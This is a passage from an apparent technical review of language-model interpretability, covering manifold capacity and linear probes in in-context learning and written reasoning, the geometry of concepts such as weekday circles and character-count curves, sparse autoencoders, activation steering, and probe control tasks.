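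Kirsanov and colleagues found that examples in the prompt clearly raised capacity, whereas Yang and colleagues found that separability changed little. These results are compatible because capacity can change without a matching change in probe accuracy, as it did in BERT. Both groups attribute large differences in accuracy to alignment.

To test how the model achieves this alignment, Yang and colleagues also switched off groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information between tokens. Induction heads look for earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them, which in these prompts is a label. Switching off the 10% of heads that best fit this description cut accuracy from 81% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Switching off the same number of heads that attend to the previous token reduced separability and cut accuracy to 33%.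 Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79%.

An accuracy of 2.5% is far below chance on tasks with only a few labels, so the model must mostly have produced tokens that were not labels. Kirsanov and colleagues also counted such answers as wrong. Poor alignment in these studies can therefore mean that the model chose the wrong label or that it didn't produce a label.

Models can also fail by choosing the wrong label. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) scored only the label tokens and found that models still made poor use of their final activation vectors. The paper kept those vectors but replaced the readout with the nearest-average rule, using 16 additional labelled prompts per category. Across six models and ten datasets, this improved performance by about 20% over the strongest alternative that used the same number of additional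 prompts. The rule worked less well on the model's output probabilities than on the activation vectors.

A similar gap appears outside classification. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read sequences generated by random processes with hidden states. In most cases, a linear readout trained on the models' activation vectors predicted the next symbol better than the models' own outputs did.

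### Good and bad sets of examples

With five examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples Kirsanov and colleagues chose, but capacity at the final layer barely changed. Even the worst sets of examples gave a higher capacity than the instruction did, and capacity changed across the layers in nearly the same way in the best and worst runs.

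Guessing among five labels would give an accuracy of 0.2, so in the worst runs many answers were probably not labels. This may also help explain why the instruction, which lists all five labels, did better than a few examples, since a prompt with fewer than five examples leaves some labels out. Scoring only the five label tokens would show how much of the variation comes from failing to name a label.

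The readout weights are the same in every run, so differences in accuracy must come from the activation vectors. These vectors can change even when capacity is almost constant. For example, if a different set of examples rotates all the vectors together, the label scores change but capacity stays exactly the same.

### Shuffled labels

Kirsanov and colleagues also swapped the category names consistently so that, for example, examples of joy were labeled "anger". The model could not reliably apply either the new labels or the original ones, but capacity was similar to when the labels were correct. They concluded that the representation was intact and that the model failed because the readout was poorly aligned with it.

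However, capacity depends only on which sentences are grouped together, and swapping the names leaves the five groups unchanged. The result therefore shows that the model still distinguishes joy from anger, but not whether it has learned the new names. The failure could lie in the layers that should connect each sentiment with its new label.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found similar confusion in eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Without examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label for 90% of film-review sentences. With eight examples that had reversed labels, it gave the true label for 47% and the reversed label for 53%. On a dataset with four news topics, 44% of answers matched the original labels and 21% matched the new ones, so about a third matched neither.

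This failure may depend on model size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models can follow reversed labels well enough to score below chance on the true labels, while small models keep to the original meanings. No comparable capacity measurements exist for models that succeed. If capacity were the same in those models, that would confirm that capacity cannot be used to tell whether a model has learned the new labels.

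### Prompts for a different task

Because every sentence has three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure how separable the categories of another were. At the sentence's own tokens, examples labelled by topic also made sentiments easier to separate, though less than examples labelled by sentiment did. Examples therefore seem to improve the representation of similar sentences in general.

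At the last token, examples of an unrelated task raised capacity in the earlier layers but lowered it in the final ones, while examples of the relevant task raised it from about layer 12 onward. Kirsanov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the model discards features it does not need for the answer as it prepares its output. The participation ratio fell in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The alignment between category centres and axes of variation did change along with capacity.

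They also tested soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors trained directly while the model's weights stay fixed. Soft prompts gave the highest accuracy, but their capacity at the last token was lower than with examples and higher than with the instruction. They acted mainly in later layers, without the peak around layer 12, and reduced the capacity of unrelated categories more than examples did.

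Kirsanov and colleagues concluded that instructions, examples and soft prompts work through different mechanisms. However, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, concluded that the mechanisms for instructions and examples partly overlap. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads that represent the task under both kinds of prompt. These heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance on 17 tasks.

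### Capacity during a written solution

Written reasoning is a different kind of context because the model produces it while solving the problem. Chun and colleagues gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested Boolean expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Each full expression is a tree of 31 operations, or nodes, in five levels. The lowest nodes combine given truth values, and each higher node combines the results of the two nodes directly below it.

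The model solved the nodes in a fixed order. For each node, it wrote a header, a line with the logic and a line with the result. It gave the correct final answer for 254 of 256 expressions (99.2%). When it had to answer immediately, it was correct 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

To measure capacity for one node, Chun and colleagues took the activation vectors for all expressions at the same point in the written solution and grouped them by whether the node was true or false. They calculated N* with the GLUE method, which gives a baseline capacity of about 0.016 for 256 unrelated points.

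At layer 20, a node's capacity started to rise as the model wrote the values that the node combines. It peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell rapidly to near the baseline. When the model reached the node's parent, the node's capacity rose again, but to a lower peak.

The first rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to all layers by the last token before the result. Afterwards, capacity for the node stayed high in the early layers but fell in the deeper ones.

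Chun and colleagues also compared the directions of the separating hyperplanes. While the model worked on a parent, one direction separated the values of left children and another the values of right children, and each stayed similar throughout the tree. This suggests that the model applies the same procedure to every node. Separating the parent's values requires at least a third direction, much as XOR requires a third coordinate.

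### Why probe accuracy stayed high

The accuracy of linear probes for a node's value also peaked around when the model solved that node, but it stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two. By then, capacity had dropped close to the baseline. Chun and colleagues propose that probe accuracy measures whether the vectors still contain the value (retention), while capacity measures whether the value is in a form the model can use for computation (readiness).

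A modest loss of accuracy can also accompany a large drop in capacity, because capacity requires every vector to be on the correct side of the hyperplane. Suppose that 256 vectors form two tight groups on opposite sides of the origin, one for true and one for false. N* is then ½ and the capacity is 4. If 10% of the vectors lie in the wrong group, a hyperplane between the groups is still 90% accurate. But by the formula for unequal labels, with random variation within the groups, N* rises to about 66 and capacity falls to 0.03, less than twice the baseline.

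Capacity can also fall while the best hyperplane stays just as accurate. As with the tall Gaussian clouds, this can happen if the vectors start to vary more for reasons unrelated to the node's value, even if the direction that encodes that value stays the same.

To be ready for use, a value must also lie along the particular directions that the next layer reads, which capacity does not measure. Kirsanov and colleagues' results show that a model can have a high capacity for a set of categories without using it well. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tests readiness more directly in models that reason about code. It keeps an activation vector fixed and compares what an external linear readout can extract from it with what the model's remaining layers can do with it.

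### Masking the written logic

A child's capacity might rise during its parent's computation only because the model is about to write the child's value again. To test this, Chun and colleagues prevented the model from rewriting the value. In one version of the Boolean task, the logic line named the children but omitted their values. In a stricter version, the model wrote asterisks in place of the whole logic expression.

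The child's capacity still rose in both versions. Capacity also rose in a second task when the model masked the logic for combined conditions, and all 256 final answers remained correct. The rise therefore does not depend on the model writing the child's value at that point. In the stricter Boolean version, nodes nearer the root had lower accuracy and lower capacity.

The vectors might instead contain only the parent's value, which often matches the child's. If the three operators are equally common and the children's values are independent coin tosses, parent and child agree two thirds of the time. By the formula for unequal labels, this agreement alone would raise the child's capacity only about 8% above the baseline. The separate directions for left and right children also suggest that the model brings back their individual values.

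The masking test does not show whether the model can remember a child's result without text, because that result is still available on its own earlier result line. The test also leaves the first and larger peak unexplained, because the model still writes the result of every node it solves. Just before the model wrote a result, the separating direction was nearly the same for all nodes, as we would expect if the model were preparing to write "True" or "False".

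Capacity starts to rise before the result is the next word, which preparation for output cannot easily explain. But the peak itself is weak evidence of computation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also distinguishes a signal of the final answer from a signal of the token the model is about to write, and warns against inferring computation from a probe trained to detect only one of them.

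### Does the model free room in its residual stream?

Chun and colleagues interpret the fall in capacity as a way to save room in the residual stream. They argue that keeping all intermediate values separable would soon fill it, so the model expands only the values it currently needs and compresses the rest. They call this Dynamic Manifold Management. In support, they report that the intrinsic dimension and participation ratio of the activation vectors were both only about 10 throughout the solution.

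The model is not obviously short of dimensions in this task. Giving each of the 31 nodes its own direction would use less than 1% of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The low measured dimension is also unsurprising, because each measurement compares vectors at the same formatting token in nearly identical solutions.

Other values could still interfere with the current computation without using up all the dimensions. Their variation would lower the current node's capacity, which is averaged over random directions. But a layer that reads fixed directions can ignore variation along others, and the consistent directions for left and right children suggest that the model has such directions.

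A simpler explanation is that the model never copies most old values into the vectors of later tokens. A node's value reaches a later token's vector only if attention copies it there or the model computes it again. The value remains in the written text, so the model can retrieve it when it computes the parent node. Capacity would then fall between the two peaks without any active compression.

The layer measurements are some evidence of a more active process, because at the same token, old values remain more separable in the early layers than in the deeper ones. This drop in separability could come from compression, but it could also come from each layer adding other information, as with the visible words in BERT.

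Chun and colleagues also found that attention from a parent to its child correlated with the child's capacity (r = 0.723 for direct children). They suggest that the model attends more to values that are still separable. The causation could easily run the other way, though. They measured the child's capacity at the parent's tokens, and attention to the child's result would copy its value there, raising the capacity.

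Models that reason without writing anything cannot use text as memory, which makes them a useful comparison. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that performs six reasoning steps entirely in its activation vectors. In a small arithmetic task, a value needed for the answer remained decodable through all six steps. This fits the idea that written text removes the need to keep a value in the vectors. However, the study used probes rather than measuring capacity, and Chun and colleagues' probes also stayed accurate for some time.

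All the evidence that losing old values frees room for new ones is correlational. One test would be to increase the number of values the model has to track and see whether old ones lose capacity sooner. Another would be to restore an old value's capacity and see whether the model makes more errors on the current node.

To test whether the model can still use a Boolean node's value after the value's capacity falls, researchers could transfer the activation vector into another run. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) did something similar with arithmetic problems, inserting vectors from individual reasoning tokens into runs where the model had to answer immediately. These vectors often led to the correct answer, even when the original written reasoning had been wrong.

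### Other models and tasks

Chun and colleagues also tested a less artificial task, deciding whether an applicant is eligible. The model reads a short description, compares details such as age and income with four thresholds, combines the results within two groups, and then combines the groups into a final decision. In one version, the model followed a fixed template, and in another it wrote its reasoning freely, with one labelled line per step. Both versions showed the same rise, fall and smaller return.

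| Task | Model | Final answer correct | All steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Eligibility, fixed template | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 43.4% |

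Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct provides the strongest replication because it also solved nearly all the Boolean problems. The pattern in gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret, and a quarter of its solutions did not follow the required format. Chun and colleagues treat the gpt-oss-20b result as only a qualitative replication.

The vectors are grouped by the correct value of each node, not by the value the model computed, so wrong answers put some vectors in the wrong group and lower the measured capacity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got all seven steps right in only 43% of problems, but if its errors were independent, it would have answered about 89% of individual steps correctly. That is enough for a pattern to appear.

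Every task in the study has a fixed tree that determines which values the model needs and when. Chun and colleagues analyzed layers, directions and attention in detail only on Boolean trees. They have not tested open-ended problems such as competition mathematics or programming, where the order of steps can differ between solutions and activation vectors are harder to align. The largest model had about 20 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether intermediate values lose capacity as quickly in models with much wider residual streams.

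## Is a concept a direction, a cluster or a curve?

Chun and colleagues tracked node values that were either true or false, so a single direction was enough to separate them. Many concepts have more than two values, and researchers disagree about their shape in a language model. Some describe them as combinations of directions, some as polytopes with the members of a category at the corners, and others as curves along which a quantity varies. These descriptions are often compatible. For example, the days of the week form seven clusters that lie roughly on a circle, and for each day, some direction separates it from the other six. Researchers mainly dispute whether the space between the clusters represents anything.

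### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). A linear readout can then recover a concept's strength, and adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the vector changes that strength.

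In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalised the hypothesis for concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that this formulation relies on pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way for many such pairs, that direction represents the concept. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a "truth direction" in 2023, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). A simple linear probe could distinguish true from false statements across a range of topics.

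The angle between two directions depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose we stretch the first axis of the final activation vectors by a factor of 3 and divide the matching readout weights by 3. Every score w·x stays the same, so the model's outputs do too. But the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Park and colleagues therefore defined a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. It also connects the direction that a probe reads with the direction that changes the concept when added to the activations.

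*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Linear separability doesn't depend on this choice, because stretching the space moves the separating hyperplane along with the points.

The hypothesis also motivates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that reconstruct an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. The weights in the sum are the entries of z = ReLU(xW), and z usually has several times as many entries as x. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it. Training needs no labels, so SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

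### Categories as polytopes

A concept such as "animal" has no natural opposite. Park and colleagues extended their theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members then corresponds to the convex hull of the members' vectors, usually a simplex. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) summarises their account of hierarchy, in which orthogonality represents the relation between a category and its subcategories. For example, the direction from "mammal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because replacing one kind of animal with another still leaves an animal.

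Xiong proposes a related picture in which each attribute corresponds to a half-space (one side of a hyperplane), and a concept is the region where the half-spaces for all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so the region for "bird" lies inside the region for "animal".

Finding simplices or orthogonality in a wide model is weak evidence. Any seven linearly independent vectors are the corners of a simplex, though not necessarily a regular one, and random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. A test therefore needs random or shuffled vectors for comparison. The geometry may also come directly from the training text, as the title of *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) suggests.

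### Seven weekdays on a line and on a circle

A regular simplex puts all members equally far apart, so it cannot represent their order. A line can represent order, but no hyperplane can separate a value in the middle from the rest. If Monday to Sunday lie in order on a line, only Monday and Sunday can each be separated from the other six days.

On a circle, a straight cut can separate any run of consecutive days, including a single day or a run from Sunday to Monday. There are seven possible first days and six possible lengths, which makes 42 runs. Adding the two dichotomies that put all the days in one group gives 44. Cover's count gives the same totals:

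| Arrangement | Dimensions | Separable dichotomies (of 128) | Groups that a hyperplane can split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 14 | Runs that include an end day |
| Circle | 2 | 44 | Any run of consecutive days |
| Simplex | 6 | 128 | Any group |

Neighbouring days of the week are close together on the circle, and a single unit can still separate any one day from the rest. It can also separate a run of consecutive days, but not the pair Tuesday and Thursday, which is probably a less useful group.

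The limit for a line applies only to a single hyperplane. A readout that compares several scores can identify every day on a line. If the days are at x = 1 to 7, for example, day k can have the score 2kx − k², which is highest for the day nearest to x. But the weights and biases grow along the line. With 150 values, the largest bias would be 22,500 in magnitude, while the correct value's score would exceed its neighbours' scores by only 1.

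### Circles in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because fixing one of its two coordinates leaves at most two possible values for the other. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months.

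A circle can arise from the statistics of text. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the principal components of the similarities are sines and cosines of the day's position. When neighbouring days are the most similar, the two largest components usually trace a circle. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues showed in 2026 how such symmetries in language shape the geometry of a model's representations.

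Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked what distances along such curves mean. They assume that the cosine similarity of two representations falls as the values they represent get further apart. If the vectors are scaled to length 1 and g(d²) is the cosine similarity for values at distance d, the squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step between values, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for longer paths.

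Distance along the curve is then proportional to distance in the concept's own space, but straight-line distance is not. For example, opposite points on a circle are 1.57 times as far apart along the circle as across it.

### A curve for counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in the current line, a quantity with far more values than the day of the week. The model needs this count to predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

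A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. The probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily, so the vectors need not lie on a line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these averages.

They also trained a variant of an SAE with 10 million features, and found ten that each respond to a range of character counts. One, for example, is active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and two features are active at most counts. Together, the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

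Each feature is a linear unit with a threshold, so it can pick out a range of counts in the middle only because the counts lie on a curve that bends, rather than on a straight line.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the curve affects the model's predictions. They first removed the subspace containing the curve from an early layer, which had a large effect on the prediction error only when the next token was a line break. They then used a prompt whose current line had reached 42 characters, leaving too little room for the next word, "aluminum". They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count, with a matching change at the previous token. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six-dimensional part of the vectors.

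Gurnee and colleagues give resolution as one of two reasons for using several dimensions. Transformers rescale their activation vectors, so points on a line can be distinguished mainly by their angle, and a line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin. With 150 counts, neighbours would be only about 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve that bends through more dimensions can be longer, so its neighbouring points can be further apart.

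This packing also produces a pattern called ringing. If points on a circle also have coordinates that go round two and three times as fast, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3. It reaches zero at 45 degrees instead of 90, so nearby points are easier to tell apart. It then falls to about −0.44 near 75 degrees and rises slightly above zero between 120 and 135 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues observed similar ripples in the character-count vectors.

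The second reason is that the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors by an inner product. If each quantity were a single number, the inner product would just multiply the two, and the result would not peak where they match. If each quantity lies on a curve, a head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets of probe vectors was about 0.25 in the residual stream but close to 1 after this rotation. The output of a single head can be similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model uses several heads with different offsets.

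In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word as curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if it is no longer than the space left, and the cases where it fits are linearly separable from those where it doesn't. A hyperplane found from average vectors predicted line breaks in real data with an AUC of 0.91.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

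The ten features depend partly on how the SAE variant was trained, so they do not show that the model itself divides the count into ten ranges. Bhalla and colleagues examined how SAEs represent curves in general. They model an activation vector as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this description is the linear representation hypothesis.

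A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold in several ways. In "capture", a small, fixed group of features represents the whole manifold, with about as many features as the manifold has linear dimensions. In "shattering", different features cover separate parts of the manifold. In "dilution", many features overlap, and no small group represents the whole manifold. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, capture worked best when about four features were active at a time. With more active features, the manifolds became diluted.

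Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding features kept improving the reconstructions of manifolds such as years and colours well beyond the number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

An SAE can therefore reconstruct a curve accurately even though no single feature reveals its shape. Two training runs could divide the same curve differently, which may explain why SAE features vary between runs. To recover a curve, researchers have to find the features that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar dictionary directions. This method failed in a comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, where grouping features by their joint activity worked better. The comparison covered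 only three manifolds with three features each, and Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Steering changes a model's output by changing its activation vectors. The usual method adds a multiple of one direction, which moves the vector along a straight line. If a concept's values lie on a curve, this line leaves the curve. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

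*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.2 1B represents the mean of a normal distribution. The model read integers sampled from the distribution and learned to predict numbers with roughly the same distribution. The activation vectors for different means formed a curve. Linear probes could tell apart nine means between 300 and 700 at every layer, with accuracy rising from 0.87 to 0.99. But a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them, which suggests that no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

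The researchers then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line towards the average vector for 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide, while steering along a fitted curve kept it close to the intended shape.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted smooth curves through the vectors for weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, and corresponding curves to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two sets of curves approximately matched, and steering along the weekday curve changed the outputs smoothly.

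### Is the weekday ring continuous?

A curve fitted to the weekday vectors runs continuously from Monday to Tuesday, even if the model never produces vectors in between. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's vector towards the previous day, and later times shifted it towards the next. This suggested that the ring of weekdays might represent time continuously. But in October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim concluded in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

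They first moved the weekday vector around a fitted ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large between days, so the response looked like a series of steps. At layer 28, close to the output, steering gave a smoother response. This may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered at that layer, found a smooth response.

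Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, the size of the change at layer 28 caused by a small change at layer 2. Earlier work had found that sensitivity tends to be low around vectors that a model normally produces. Here, sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, which extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days relative to the sensitivity at the days.

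| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In the two larger models, the contrast is strong along the ring but modest when all directions are included. In GPT-2 XL, it is weak along the ring and almost absent overall. Excluding the weekday names from the output reduced the changes in Llama but did not remove the sevenfold pattern. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the vectors a model normally produces.

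They tested time more directly by giving Llama sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different clock times. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, clock times shifted a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously, the earliest and latest hours should shift the vector by about half the angle between neighbouring days, or roughly 26 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vector about as much as the time phrases did.

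Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to continue sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" by up to half the distance to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model's predictions therefore depend on a representation of time of day that lies mostly outside the ring.

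Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about the day. This was tested with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the vectors moved inwards along the line between one day's position and the ring's centre, instead of around the ring. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

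The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days because their spokes are too close together for the vectors to form clearly separate groups. The test also used the vector at the full stop, but in natural text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the weekday.

Finally, they examined the weekday token in 32,799 excerpts of web text. Vectors for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii. To find out why, they replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors. The spread fell to 0.23 and seven clusters appeared, which suggests that context had mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days together. Seven clusters were expected, since every excerpt ended in one of seven weekday names.

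These results count against the claim that the ring represents time of day and are some evidence that it does not represent uncertainty either. They do not refute the circular arrangement. The 44 separable dichotomies depend only on the positions of the seven days, so they hold even if the points between the days have no meaning. The results also do not show whether the model uses the ring for weekday arithmetic.

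The results may not apply to quantities with many closely spaced values. Probes for the character count had a typical error of five characters, so the representations of neighbouring counts overlap, unlike those of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues leave tests on continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Such tests should include steering at early layers, since Sarfati and colleagues steered successfully along the activation curve at the last layer, where smooth changes in the output are easiest to obtain.

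### How context moves a concept

The shared shifts in the weekday study raise the question of whether context moves all concepts in the same way. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) investigates this in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It treats a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears, much like the word manifolds measured in BERT.

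One experiment measured the effect of context by putting about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept:") and five others that directed attention to aspects such as feelings or typical situations. A word's displacement is its vector in one of the five other prompts minus its vector in the neutral prompt. The first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance among displacements, so the displacements differed from word to word in many directions.

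The words also moved in partly similar directions. Hu and colleagues report the mean squared angle between each word's displacement and the average direction, and their values correspond to typical angles of about 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions would give angles close to 90 degrees. A single steering vector can therefore reproduce much of the direction of the change, but it misses the part specific to each word.

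The differences between words were partly systematic. In the four models with reported correlations, concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract words (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (−0.22 to −0.32). These relationships are consistent but leave most of the variation unexplained.

Hu and colleagues also found similar patterns across models. They predicted how far and in which direction a word would move in one model from the movements of other words in that model. They weighted the other words using similarities between movements in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models they tested, these predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights.

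If context moves all the concepts by the same vector, a hyperplane that moves with them separates them just as well, but a readout with a fixed bias may fail. The part of the displacement that differs between words can change which concepts are separable. It also widens each concept's point cloud when we combine several contexts, as happened with visible words in BERT.

### Does a concept need to be a smooth manifold?

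In 2025, Robinson and colleagues tested whether token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, form a smooth manifold. According to Mabrok, the embeddings failed both this test and a test for a fiber bundle, a more general structure. On a smooth d-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of points within a small distance r of any point grows as r^d, with the same d everywhere. Irregularly arranged points need not follow this rule.

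Mabrok argues that smooth structure may still appear in later layers, where vectors depend on context. He reports intrinsic dimensions and curvature that are consistent with this, but they do not prove that the vectors lie on a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues similarly call the term "manifold" partly convention and partly hope.

The failed tests concern the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, so they do not rule out a smooth curve for one quantity, such as the character count, in a later layer. They also do not affect the definition of a category as a cloud of points, because the convex-hull test and manifold capacity apply to any finite clouds, however irregular. Smoothness matters when researchers interpret distances along a curve, as Modell and colleagues do, or steer a model through points where they have observed no activation vectors.

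## Does separability show that the model uses the concept?

Researchers looking for a concept in a language model usually start with a linear probe, whatever the concept's shape. By Cover's count, a hyperplane in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream can separate any labelling of up to 4,096 points in general position, so a probe can reach 100% training accuracy on 4,000 sentences even if we label them "true" or "false" by tossing a coin. With 10,000 sentences, a random labelling is almost certainly not separable, so a perfect fit would be evidence that the labels are related to the vectors.

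Researchers therefore test probes on held-out examples, which were not used in training. A probe that has fitted labels assigned by coin toss gets about half of these right. Held-out accuracy well above chance shows that the vectors carry information about the label, but not where that information came from. It may already have been easy to read from the input words, or the probe may rely on something that tends to accompany the concept, such as a sentence's topic.

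The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a probe's success on such examples "weak decodability". Strong decodability requires the same probe to stay accurate, without retraining, when researchers systematically alter the inputs. Neither kind of decodability shows that the model uses the information.

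### Control tasks

Most words in a held-out sentence also occur in the training sentences, so a probe for parts of speech can do well by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which randomly gives each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe can learn them only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

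They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on an untrained encoder that processed ELMo's word vectors with random weights.

| Vectors | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
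| Untrained encoder | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

Probes on the untrained encoder scored within a percentage point of those on both ELMo layers, so probes can reach nearly the same accuracy without any learned use of context. The gap was wider on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe on the untrained encoder was right 79.9% of the time on this task, compared with 89.7% for ELMo's first layer.

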